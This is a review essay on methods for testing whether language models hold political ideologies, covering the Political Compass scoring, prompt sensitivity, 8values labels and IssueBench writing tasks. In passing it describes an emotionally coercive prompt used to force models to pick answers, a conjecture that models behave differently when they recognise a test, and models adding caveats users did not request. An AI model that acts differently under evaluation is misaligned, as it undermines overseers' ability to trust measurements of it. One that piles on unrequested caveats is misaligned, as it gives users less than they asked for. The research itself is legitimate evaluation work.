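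A belief that sounds close to Marx's account of class conflict is common even on the right. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether "when some people get richer, others usually must get poorer". Overall, 47 percent agreed, with agreement at 59 percent among liberals and 31 percent among conservatives. Marx's theory does not require this belief, because wages and profits can rise together when output grows.

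### What people mean by "socialism"

Few people who like socialism seem to have ownership of industry in mind. When Gallup asked what is good about socialism, 26 percent named a safety net or affordable basic services and 23 percent named equality. The most common answer, from 30 percent, was "nothing". Support for the other side varies with the term used, with 81 percent viewing "free enterprise" positively but only 54 percent viewing "capitalism" positively.

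In August 2026, YouGov (2026) asked which of 24 things are examples of socialism. The most common choice was free healthcare for all, at 65 percent. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to count public libraries (47 percent against 18) and fire departments (39 against 17), so a Democrat who praises socialism may have public services like these in mind. Pew Research Center (2022) reports that people with a positive view of socialism were more likely to mention Finland and Denmark, while critics were more likely to cite Venezuela.

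People also disagree about who counts as a socialist. According to YouGov's *Which politicians Americans say are socialists* (2026), 58 percent of very conservative Americans and 27 percent of very liberal ones called Barack Obama a socialist. A model trained on text from both groups has therefore learned at least two uses of the word.

People can use "Marxist" even more loosely. The Washington Times (2021) quoted a pollster who found millennials "more accepting of Marxist views" than older Americans. Many free-market libertarians would agree with two of the statements that millennials were most likely to agree with: that God does not exist or cannot be known, and that sex outside marriage is ethically permissible.

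*Ideology in America* (2012), by Christopher Ellis and James Stimson, separates the label people choose (symbolic ideology) from the policies they support (operational ideology). Many Americans call themselves conservative but want the government to do more. The June YouGov poll shows a similar gap on the left, with 8 percent accepting the label "socialist" and about half the country accepting several policies that democratic socialists champion. The output "I am not a socialist" therefore shows only that a model rejects the label, and output supporting public housing doesn't show whether the model would accept it.

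### Do political views come in sets?

Inferring a theory from a policy would be easier if people's political views came in predictable sets. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) called this predictability "constraint". In the static sense, constraint is how well one can predict a person's other attitudes from one that is known. In the dynamic sense, it is how likely a change in one belief is to force changes in others.

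Converse argued that politicians and activists have fairly constrained views and most voters do not. Voters' answers on different policies correlated only weakly. Among American adults at the time, those who favoured more welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

Converse explained this partly by how beliefs spread. A few people work out a system of ideas, and others receive it as a package and may learn which ideas go together without learning why. For instance, he expected most Americans to know that "Communists are atheists", but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

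Later researchers objected that Converse had made voters look more confused than they are. Survey answers are noisy, because people misread questions or answer carelessly, and noise weakens correlations. If $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion, and it is the same for both questions, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = \rho \times r_{\text{true}}.$$

With a reliability of $\rho = 0.5$ for each question, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.3. Averaging five equally noisy questions on each subject would raise the observed correlation to 0.5. Christopher Achen made the argument about measurement error in 1975, and Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder developed it in 2008. The same noise affects a study that asks a model one question per subject.

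Coppock and Green (2020) review this debate in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*. Constraint seems to have grown since Converse's day, though perhaps only among the most politically active, and may be higher outside the United States. They still largely agree with Converse, citing an estimate that only 20 to 40 percent of the American public have views that are constrained in the static sense. Mixed outlooks also appear in current polling. For example, Echelon Insights (2026) describes a group, 9 percent of the electorate, that is sceptical of regulation but wants a robust welfare state.

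Coppock and Green tested dynamic constraint by giving randomly chosen people information or arguments about one issue, then measuring their attitudes on that issue and related ones. Opinions on the target issue moved, but related opinions moved little or not at all. This was true even of political elites, whose views fitted together well at any one time. Coppock and Green suggest that elites' views stay consistent because other people criticise them for inconsistency, rather than because they adjust one belief to fit another. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, also ask whether constraint comes from principled reasoning or from social pressure.

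Language models probably learn many common packages of political views. Newspaper columns, party programmes and campaign speeches repeatedly present certain views together, so a model trained to predict such text should learn that support for unions often appears near support for public healthcare. Its answers could then be more consistent than an ordinary voter's, even if no theory connects them.

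### Tests of adherence

A passage is good evidence of adherence to Marxism only if a Marxist would be much more likely to write it than a sympathetic outsider. The obvious place to look is the reasons given in the text. It might say that the packers deserve more because of the heat, the rent or the company's record profits, but non-Marxists could give any of these reasons. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an agent's note to its successors mentions "having no voice" under arbitrary rules, which is a complaint any trade unionist could make. A Marxist reason would be that the packers are in this position because someone else owns the warehouse and lives partly on their work.

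A model can pass that test by repeating memorised reasons, so an evaluator should also try new cases. Suppose that the packers buy the warehouse, run it as a cooperative, and every December hire temporary workers who get no vote and no share of the profit. A trade unionist will ask what the temporary workers earn, while a writer who reasons from Marx's theory should notice that the packers now employ these workers and take part of what they produce.

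Theories also have *unwelcome implications*. Under traditional Marxist theory, a well-liked café owner who pays an employee generously and makes a modest profit from his work still exploits him. Someone who only borrows Marxist language to criticise large companies will usually want to make an exception for her. A Marxist can say that she has done nothing cruel and that the amount is trivial, but needs a reason from within the theory to deny that she exploits him.

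A text that adheres to a theory should also *reject rival explanations* where they conflict with it. An economist might say that packers earn little because the warehouse is the only large employer in town, and that a second employer would bid their pay up to what their work is worth. A Marxist can agree that wages would rise, but not that competition between employers would end exploitation. A text that accepts both accounts in full describes the two theories without adhering to either.

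A stricter version of these tests could follow Coppock and Green's design. An evaluator could ask a model about the strike in many separate conversations and, in a random half of them, add that the packers own all the company's shares, keeping the heat, pay and pace of work the same. If the model's judgments depend on who owns the company, claims about exploitation should largely disappear from that half while complaints about the heat remain. If the claims about exploitation continue unchanged, the model was probably using the word to mean bad conditions.

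These tests apply only to the Marxist claims a text makes, and only when the evaluator has not asked for Marxism. A competent model told to write as a Marxist should pass all four, which would show only that it can reproduce the theory.

### Applying a theory without holding it

In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested this kind of knowledge using the theories of Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick. Rawls judged inequalities by their effect on the worst off, whereas Nozick thought any distribution of property was just if people had acquired it fairly, exchanged it voluntarily and put right past injustices.

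Asghari and Biały asked the models how to turn a world of thinking two-dimensional shapes into a just one "according to" Rawls or Nozick. In this world, shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, and no shape can influence how many angles it gets. The researchers searched Google and found no earlier discussion of either philosopher and geometric shapes, so a model was unlikely to have memorised an answer.

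The researchers first tested how familiar four of the models were with the philosophers' writing by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a passage more easily. A famous passage from Rawls scored between 2.3 and 4.0, and one from Nozick between 3.2 and 13.9, while a random quotation from a colleague scored over 140 on every model. They then graded answers from seven models much as they would grade student essays, judging how well each model recalled the theory, applied it, and reflected on its answer.

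All seven models recalled Rawls's theory correctly, and five applied it well. Four recalled Nozick's theory fully and four applied it well, but they were not the same four. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, recalled Nozick's theory only partly but applied it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, credited Nozick with the maximin principle, a rule about helping the worst off that philosophers associate with Rawls. It also misread the scenario when discussing Rawls, treating the shapes with fewer angles as the disadvantaged ones.

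Only QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did well on all three measures for both philosophers. Its answer on Rawls began with a proposal to compensate shapes with many angles, then included the point that the theory might allow triangles to dominate the council if their decisions helped everyone else. Its answer on Nozick was that the council could be just, however unequal, if nobody's rights had been violated.

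These were models from 2024, and Asghari and Biały graded the answers by their own reading, which they admit an answer's style may have influenced. Even so, the result for QwQ-32B-preview shows that a model can apply a theory without endorsing it. It argued competently from two theories that contradict each other about when inequality is just. Nobody can consistently hold both, so its skill with Rawls was no sign that it was a Rawlsian. The researchers say they were testing comprehension, not classifying the models' ideologies.

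Failure would be more informative, because a model that cannot distinguish Nozick's principles from Rawls's is not reasoning from Nozick's theory, whatever it outputs about liberty. To learn whether a capable model favours either theory, a researcher could leave out the philosophers' names, ask what would make the world of shapes just, and record which principles the model selects across many runs and invented worlds.

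### When weak signs add up

Someone who calls a model Marxist may point to several signs together, such as its support for unions, public housing, free tuition, a national health plan and higher taxes on the rich. Bayes' rule supports this argument up to a point, because the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Approval of unions had a likelihood ratio of only 1.42, but ten independent signs of that strength have a combined ratio of about 33, which would raise the probability of Marxism from 2 to 41 percent, and twenty would raise it to 96 percent.

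The multiplication is valid only if, among Marxists and non-Marxists separately, holding one of the views makes the others no more likely. In that case, only 3 percent of non-Marxists would hold all ten, but ordinary left-wing voters tend to hold many of them together. If 20 percent of non-Marxists hold all ten, the views together have a ratio of at most 5, and the probability of Marxism rises to at most about 9 percent.

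Converse found that people's political views only weakly predict one another, which helps the person making the accusation here. Goldberg and colleagues measured three economic beliefs, including the one about the rich and the poor, and found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 in size. In the YouGov poll, just 56 percent of those who wanted a national health plan also wanted to expand Obamacare, the existing system of subsidised and regulated insurance. Among the general public, then, a long list of left-wing positions is stronger evidence of a political leaning than its first item alone. The list adds less evidence when it comes from a politician, an activist or a model that has learned to produce their combinations of positions. Ten articles from one model are even less independent if they all answer the same prompt.

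A long list of independent signs cannot separate two outlooks that predict them equally well. A social democrat would support unions, public housing and a national health plan about as often as a Marxist would, so each sign has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two, and the combined ratio also stays close to 1. Claims that social democrats usually reject are much stronger evidence of Marxism. Two independent claims with a ratio of 40 each would raise the probability of Marxism from 2 to 97 percent. The real figure would be lower for claims such as the theory of surplus value and the Marxist account of class, which are not fully independent because people often learn them from the same books.

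## Questionnaires that place models on a political map

Many researchers give a model a whole political questionnaire and combine the answers into a score, because one policy view reveals little about a writer's outlook. They often use an online quiz designed for people. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has been on the web since 2001 and turns 62 answers into a point on a two-dimensional map.

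### How the test turns answers into a position

The test consists of 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" and "all authority should be questioned". They cover the economy, the respondent's country and the world, personal values, wider society, religion and sex. For each one, the respondent chooses "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

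The website gives every answer a number of points and adds them up. If $w_q(a)$ is the number of economic points for giving answer $a$ to proposition $q$, the economic coordinate is

$$E = \sum_{q=1}^{62} w_q(a_q),$$

and a second set of points produces the social coordinate in the same way. Both run from −10 to +10. Negative numbers mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, while positive numbers mean right and authoritarian. A respondent with two negative scores is in the "libertarian left" quadrant.

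The site does not publish the points, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues worked them out in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They submitted 372 random sets of answers, recorded the resulting coordinates, and used 322 of the sets to solve for the points. Their solution predicted the other 50 results with a typical error of about 0.003. Of the 62 propositions, 18 affect only the economic score and 43 affect only the social score. The remaining one, about whether a free market needs limits on the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither, although it sounds like an obvious test of economic views. In an earlier reconstruction, other researchers counted 17 economic and 45 social propositions.

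Switching an answer from one extreme to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average, more than twice the average change of 0.47 in the social score. The economic score therefore depends on fewer answers.

Suppose a model scores −3 on both axes, and a small change in the prompt moves three of its economic answers from the leftmost option to the rightmost. Its economic score rises by $3 \times 1.11 = 3.33$ to +0.33, slightly right of centre, although 59 of its 62 answers are unchanged. Three equally large changes on social propositions would move its social score by only 1.41 points, to −1.59, and it would take seven to cross the centre.

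### Why random answers look moderate

On each proposition that counts, two of the four answers move the score one way and two move it the other. A model that picks answers at random will therefore average (0, 0), the centre of the map, over many tests, but a single random test usually misses the centre. Debevc and colleagues report variances of 3.91 and 1.54 for random answering, which give standard deviations of about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social one. One test with an economic score of −2 is thus weak evidence that a model leans left.

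A score near the centre can come from mild answers, from strong answers that cancel out, or from answers unrelated to the propositions. Google's Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, scored close to (0, 0), as a moderate would, even though almost four in five of its answers were one of the two "strongly" options. Exactly half of its answers pointed toward the libertarian left, as would be expected by chance.

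A model that ignores the propositions can still score far from the centre. Agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic propositions and as right-wing on the other nine, so a model that always gives the same answer has an economic score of zero. On the social propositions, agreement counts in one direction on 31 and in the other on 12. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores about (0, +4.36), well into the authoritarian half. The sign is doubtful, since the same paper describes a prompt that made models agree more and moved them toward the authoritarian side. Whichever sign is correct, an evaluator who never changes the order of the options could mistake a habit of picking the first one for a political position. To prevent this, Debevc and colleagues reverse the order of the answers, the letters attached to them,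 or both, and average the results.

### Early results and forced choice

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, February 2024) found twelve studies that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. The earliest, by Jochen Hartmann and colleagues in January 2023, described ChatGPT as pro-environmental and left-libertarian, and several others also put chatbots in the libertarian left quadrant. The twelve studies are not fully independent evidence, because all of them tested some version of GPT-3.5 and seven tested no other model. Only three checked whether the results survived any change beyond repeating the same prompts.

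Ten of the twelve used *forced choice*, a format in which the model must pick one of a few fixed answers. To test the effect of this format, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and the four options but left out the instruction to choose. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, never picked an option, and a fourth GPT model picked one only once. The model that picked an option most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so on 76 percent of the propositions.

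The researchers then read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were refusals to answer. The models were therefore mostly responding to the question, but in a way that the test cannot score.

Pressing models to pick an option worked on some of them. The most forceful prompt claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 81 percent of the time under the forcing prompts, while GPT-4 almost never did under any of them. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. Comparing forced scores can therefore leave out the models that are best at staying neutral.

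Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model does not take sides by default, the side it picks when forced to choose is poor evidence of its politics. Some earlier researchers thought that forcing a choice gets past trained disclaimers and reveals a bias that the disclaimers hide. That could be true, but the claim needs evidence that forced answers predict what a model does elsewhere, such as which facts it includes in a report on a warehouse strike.

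Even with forced choice, small changes in wording moved the results. Röttger and colleagues tested two models that usually complied, using ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition. These were the results furthest apart for each model.

| Model | What the question asked | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" on the proposition | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |
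| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | To "state" its opinion | −3.2 | −4.4 |

For each model, the gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's own chart for the 2020 election. A few changed answers are enough to produce it. Based on the average points in the later reconstruction, moving one and a half answers from one extreme to the other would shift GPT-3.5's economic score by 1.7. Across the ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 14. Both models also switched from agreeing to disagreeing on about a third of the propositions when they wrote free text instead of choosing an option. All four points in the table are still in the libertarian left quadrant, so the experiment undermines the exact coordinates much more than the general direction.

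### Three hundred ways of asking

Question wording is only one of the choices an evaluator makes. Debevc and colleagues varied many of these choices together for eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 14 languages, several preambles and instructions, letters or numbers as answer keys, and different orders for the options. There were far too many combinations to test them all, so they drew 300 for each model and condition, using a sampling method that gives each setting roughly equal use. They read the probability the model gave to each of the four answer keys, rather than having it write an answer, and calculated the average coordinate those probabilities imply.

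This design makes it possible to split the variation in a score into two parts. If $C$ is the coordinate and $s$ is one way of asking, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

The first term, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the model's uncertainty between answers when the prompt stays the same. The second, prompt sensitivity, is how far the average position moves when the prompt changes. They split prompt sensitivity into a part explained by known factors, such as language, and an unexplained remainder.

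Suppose a model's score averages −2 under half of the prompts and −4 under the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 for each prompt. The variance within prompts is 1 and the variance between prompts is also 1, so the total variance is 2. Repeating a single prompt measures only the variance within prompts.

Language had one of the largest effects on the coordinates, often shifting them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions, the answer keys and the order of the options also mattered, while running the models at lower numerical precision changed little. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved scores about as much as French and German, so the language effect did not simply separate widely used languages from the rest. Debevc and colleagues attribute the effect to translation and to uneven training across languages, and do not think it shows that a model reasons about politics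 differently in each language.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, does not solve the problem. If a model puts 51 percent on "agree" and 49 percent on "disagree", it will answer "agree" every time and look certain. A slight rewording that reverses those percentages will change every answer to "disagree". Debevc and colleagues found that total variation stayed about the same in the larger models at lower temperatures, but more of it came from the prompt.

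After this averaging, the larger models still landed mostly in the libertarian left quadrant. The share of left-leaning answers to economic propositions rose with model size, from 50 percent for the smallest Gemma model to 71 percent for the largest, and from 55 to 67 percent in the Qwen family. This is good evidence that the lean depends on the content of the propositions, because averaging would cancel out a habit of picking a certain letter or position. The pattern is fairly loose, though, since about three in ten of the largest Gemma model's answers point the other way.

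Reading probabilities counts only the four permitted answers, so a model that would almost always decline to choose still receives a position on the map, and the averaging cannot correct this. When Debevc and colleagues had the Qwen models write an answer before classifying it, turning on the models' reasoning mode moved the economic score 0.33 points further left. They could match only 12 prompts per model between the written and multiple-choice versions, which is too few to establish how the two methods compare.

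### Neutral training text moves the scores too

A model's answers can also change after *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on a particular kind of text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of fine-tuning, the prompt, and the settings that control how a model picks words. They fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, four with political content and four without, and collected 2,693 complete test results.

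The settings that control how a model picks words had little effect on its scores. The prompt affected every model's economic scores, but its effect on social scores was less consistent. Fine-tuning usually shifted the scores too, and whether the training text was political seemed to make no difference. With each model, task and axis counted separately, scores changed significantly in 26 of 32 comparisons after training on neutral text and in 24 of 32 after training on political text. The results were similar for 8values, another online quiz.

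Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they doubt that the test measures political bias in models. Their evidence supports this doubt, but the count shows only that the scores moved. Political text could have moved them further or in a more consistent direction. For one classification task, Gemma's social score barely changed after neutral training but changed very clearly after political training. The safest conclusion is that a shift in the score after fine-tuning is not enough to show that a model learned a political view from the text.

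### A questionnaire from survey research

The propositions themselves are part of the problem. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that the Political Compass site gives little information about how its creators developed or tried out the test. Some propositions are loaded, and others are irrelevant to politics, such as "Astrology accurately explains many things". For comparison, Faulborn and colleagues added political statements from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which social scientists have used for decades.

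Each statement had three versions: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, and one from the other side of politics. For example, a statement supporting a strong leader who need not bother with parliament became one supporting a leader who answers to it. Combining each version with ten different introductions gave 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered every prompt three times, mostly in free text, and a program classified the 88,110 answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

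For the statements on one side, the bias is the share of relevant answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The total is

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{\text{Bias}_{\text{right}} - \text{Bias}_{\text{left}}}{2},$$

which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70 percent of the left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, its left bias is 0.5. If it agrees with 30 percent of the right-wing ones and disagrees with 60 percent, its right bias is −0.3, and the total is $(-0.3 - 0.5)/2 = -0.4$. A model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 on each side and a total of 0. The formula removes the effect of habitual agreement, but zero still does not prove moderation.

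Models with assistant training again leaned left, more than those with only basic training did. For some of them, including GPT-3.5, the Political Compass propositions produced a larger bias than the survey statements did. Faulborn and colleagues also found that scores were often unstable across prompts, even with the better questionnaire. They discarded about a third of the answers because the program's classification confidence was too low. Hedged answers may be harder to classify, in which case discarding them would make the models look more decided than they were.

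### Three tests and 26 models

If several tests measure the same political views, they should agree about which models are further left or more libertarian. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models three tests, the Political Compass Test, 8values and SapplyValues, ten times each. On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models were in the libertarian left quadrant. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was just outside it.

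The Political Compass economic scores agreed closely with those from 8values (a correlation of 0.92) and SapplyValues (0.91). The social scores agreed less closely. SapplyValues has separate scores for support for authority and for cultural progressivism. The Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with the first (0.03) and a correlation of 0.64 or 0.72 with the second, depending on the analysis.

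| Model | Political Compass social score | SapplyValues authority | SapplyValues progressivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | −5.8 | −4.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | −5.8 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −7.8 | 1.3 | 7.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | −1.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini have equally libertarian scores on the Political Compass, but on SapplyValues Grok 4 scores as strongly anti-authority and GPT-5 mini as slightly pro-authority. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the most libertarian Political Compass score of all 26 models, yet it also scores as slightly pro-authority on SapplyValues. For language models, a "libertarian" result on the Political Compass therefore probably reflects progressive answers on topics such as sex and religion more than opposition to state power.

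Sakhawat and colleagues also tested seven models with the ten question wordings from Röttger and colleagues. Differences between the models accounted for 90 to 98 percent of the variance on the axes they highlight, and wording for less than 2 percent. These shares depend on how far apart the models are, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that wording matters. If the models' positions have a standard deviation of 3 points and wording adds a standard deviation of 0.4 points, wording accounts for $0.16/9.16$, or 1.7 percent, of the variance. The same 0.4 points would matter a great deal when comparing two similar models.

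The seven models also answered in a strict template that required a single code and in which only one sentence changed. With a fixed template, an evaluator can be fairly confident that one model scores further left than another. But the coordinates may change with the language or the answer format, which Sakhawat and colleagues kept the same.

### Do the tests agree about the direction?

Defenders of the general finding that models lean left can accept most of these criticisms. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) concedes that much of the research, especially the questionnaire work, has poor methodology, but argues that the many papers reporting the same lean are convincing together. The lean also persisted in a better-controlled test described in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which used the official scoring and presented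 the options in both orders. The GPT model that served as the starting point was still firmly in the libertarian left quadrant.

Ten forced-choice studies of GPT-3.5 could all be wrong for the same reason, so a result from a different method adds more evidence than an eleventh questionnaire. Rozado, who ran some of the early questionnaire studies, also compared the language of model outputs with remarks in the US Congress. Text from every chatbot in the comparison was closer to Democrats' remarks than to Republicans', and models without assistant training leaned the same way less strongly. This result cannot be an artifact of forced choice, although similar vocabulary does not establish similar opinions.

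*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) has the strongest evidence against extending the finding beyond questionnaires. Barmettler gave 66 models the questions from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were to the left of the parliament's average. Eight leading models then voted on 48 real referendums after reading the summary from the official booklet. These eight models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower in the referendums.

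Part of this change may come from the study's design, since the questionnaire had four answers and the referendums only yes or no. Barmettler warns against reading too much into the size of the differences for that reason. Grok supported only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral only 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which looks more like a preference for the status quo than an ideology. GPT-5.4 agreed with the voters on 47 of the 48, but it may have learned many of the results in training, since the votes went back to 2021.

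The questionnaires consistently place recent chatbots left of centre on economic questions. It is less clear what else the scores predict. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles and found no significant relationship between a model's questionnaire scores and its errors. With only 26 models, they could have missed a modest relationship.

### How 8values names an ideology

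Most of these tests give only a position on a map, but 8values also gives the respondent the name of an ideology. It has four axes: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. The respondent rates each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the quiz converts the answers into percentages. It then compares these with the ideal percentages for each of 47 ideologies and picks the nearest match.

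"Nearest" has its ordinary geometrical meaning, extended to four dimensions. If a respondent's scores for equality, globe, authority and progress are $x_1$ to $x_4$, and an ideology's are $y_1$ to $y_4$, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + (x_2-y_2)^2 + (x_3-y_3)^2 + (x_4-y_4)^2}.$$

The coordinates below come from a list of 38 ideologies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, rather than from 8values' own similar list. Suppose a model scores 90 for equality, 75 for globe and 50 for progress, and its authority score is 29 in one run and 31 in the next.

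| Label | Equality | Globe | Authority | Progress | Distance at 29 | Distance at 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Socialism | 80 | 80 | 20 | 50 | **14.4** | 15.7 |
| Marxism | 100 | 70 | 40 | 50 | 15.7 | **14.4** |

The model scores as a libertarian socialist in the first run and as a Marxist in the second. Even if fifty statements counted equally toward the authority score, completely reversing one answer would move the score by two points.

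Real models can be just as close to a boundary. Sakhawat and colleagues report average 8values scores for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. These scores place it 20.9 points from Social Democracy and 21.1 from Social Liberalism on the Hugging Face list. Raising its progress score by 0.2 would switch the label, and that score had a standard deviation of 2.4 across the ten runs. The model is also not very near either ideology, but nearest-match labelling always returns a name, however distant the match.

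The quiz's makers warn that the match is "much less accurate than the values and axes". To help them adjust the system, they invite users to send in the label they would have preferred. On the project's public issue list, one user complained in 2021 that many people the quiz calls libertarian socialists should be democratic socialists. The coordinates thus reflect the makers' judgment about where each ideology belongs. Pew Research Center's *How We Identified Your Typology Group* describes a quiz that also looks for the nearest match, but its seven groups come from a national survey of 10,013 people. A Pew label at least means that the respondent answered somewhat like an actual group of Americans.

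On the Hugging Face list, Marxism and Social Democracy have the same scores for globe, authority and progress, but Marxism has 100 for equality and Social Democracy has 60. A respondent who matches both on the other three axes is labelled a social democrat with an equality score of 79 and a Marxist with 81. The equality score rises with support for progressive taxes and social programmes, and the calculation does not include whether the respondent thinks that profit is unpaid labour or that classes are in conflict. A model can therefore be labelled Marxist by favouring redistribution strongly enough.

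## Political stance in ordinary writing tasks

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for an essay, a speech or a post about something they care about than to give it a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four permitted answers. A questionnaire score may not predict what the model writes in response to such requests. For instance, models sometimes switched sides on Political Compass propositions when they could answer in free text. A questionnaire is also easy to recognise as a test. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, argues that a model may answer differently when it recognises a test than it would answer a user, though the paper does not check whether this happens. Several research groups now collect texts of the kinds users request and judge the stance of each text.

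### How IssueBench builds its prompts

For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built 2.49 million writing requests from real user messages. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from public records of chatbot conversations. Filters and a GPT-4 classifier reduced these to about 32,000 political prompts in English. Software then grouped similar prompts. The researchers discarded groups that were spam or very toxic and took one issue from each of the remaining 212. The issues include "the legalization of marijuana", "the Yugoslav Wars" and "capitalism".

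Annotators made the 3,916 writing templates from the same messages. They took the requests for help with writing, replaced the subject of each with a blank, and deleted any words that favoured a side. They kept everything else, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem".

Each issue has three framings. The neutral one names the issue ("capitalism"), and the other two add a judgment ("capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"). Crossing everything with everything gives

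$$212 \text{ issues} \times 3 \text{ framings} \times 3{,}916 \text{ templates} = 2{,}490{,}576 \text{ prompts.}$$

For the warehouse strike, this would mean thousands of requests for blogs, speeches and song lyrics about the walkout, then the same requests about the walkout being a good idea and about it being a bad idea. The requests use the same templates for every issue, so a difference between two issues cannot come from the format, even though a speech usually takes a side where a report may not.

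A language model then places each text in one of six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, or refusal. "Mostly" means that the text mentions the other side but clearly leans one way.

### What ten models wrote

Röttger and colleagues ran 1,000 of the templates on ten models in November 2024 and July 2025. They counted a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts fell in one category. With neutral framing, every model had a clear tendency on at least 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had a clear tendency on 180 of the 212 issues. Its texts tended to be in favour on 67, neutral on 69 and against on 44.

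Some of these tendencies are what almost anyone would want. GPT-4o-mini wrote most negatively about subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, and 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies. The model was neutral on the ethics of abortion. But it wrote almost entirely in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, both of which Americans disagree about.

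A user's request could usually override a model's default stance. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently in favour of 167 issues when the prompt was positive and consistently against 197 when it was negative, often adding a caveat the user had not requested. But across all ten models, the more often a model wrote purely in favour of an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely against it on request (a correlation of −0.58).

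To compare models, Röttger and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_c$ and $Q_c$ are the shares of two models' texts in category $c$, and $M_c$ is the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log_2\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log_2\frac{Q_c}{M_c}.$$

The divergence between two models is 0 when they use each category equally often and 1 when they never use the same category. The average across issues was below 0.03 for every pair of models, which the researchers call strikingly similar. Models with a divergence this low can still differ visibly. If one model wrote in favour of an issue 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and both were otherwise neutral, their divergence would be 0.029.

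A stance on one issue does not place a model on the left or right, so the researchers needed an outside comparison. On 20 issues that divide the US parties, they compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on iSideWith, a US website where people answer political questions. On a scale from −1 (everyone against) to +1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average 0.27 from the Democrats and 0.77 from the Republicans, and closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On the death penalty, the models were well to the left of both parties' voters, at about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04. The lean that questionnaires detect therefore also appears in essays and blog posts, at least on these issues, although the website's users are volunteers who may not represent American voters.

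### Other tasks and less formulaic prompts

IssueBench covers only writing assistance. Chalkidis added requests for information and for the model's opinion, and found that templates suit them badly because real questions rarely split into a reusable sentence and a removable topic. As an alternative, Chalkidis had Claude Opus 4.8 write new prompts based on real ones. Human judges who saw one prompt of each kind ranked the real one first 39 percent of the time, the model-written one 36 percent and the templated one 25 percent.

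The two kinds of artificial prompt gave different results. For the same model, topic and user stance, templated prompts made the model appear to lean further towards whatever phrase filled the blank. The effect was clearest when the prompt was supposed to be neutral. The researcher's wording can therefore account for part of a measured slant.

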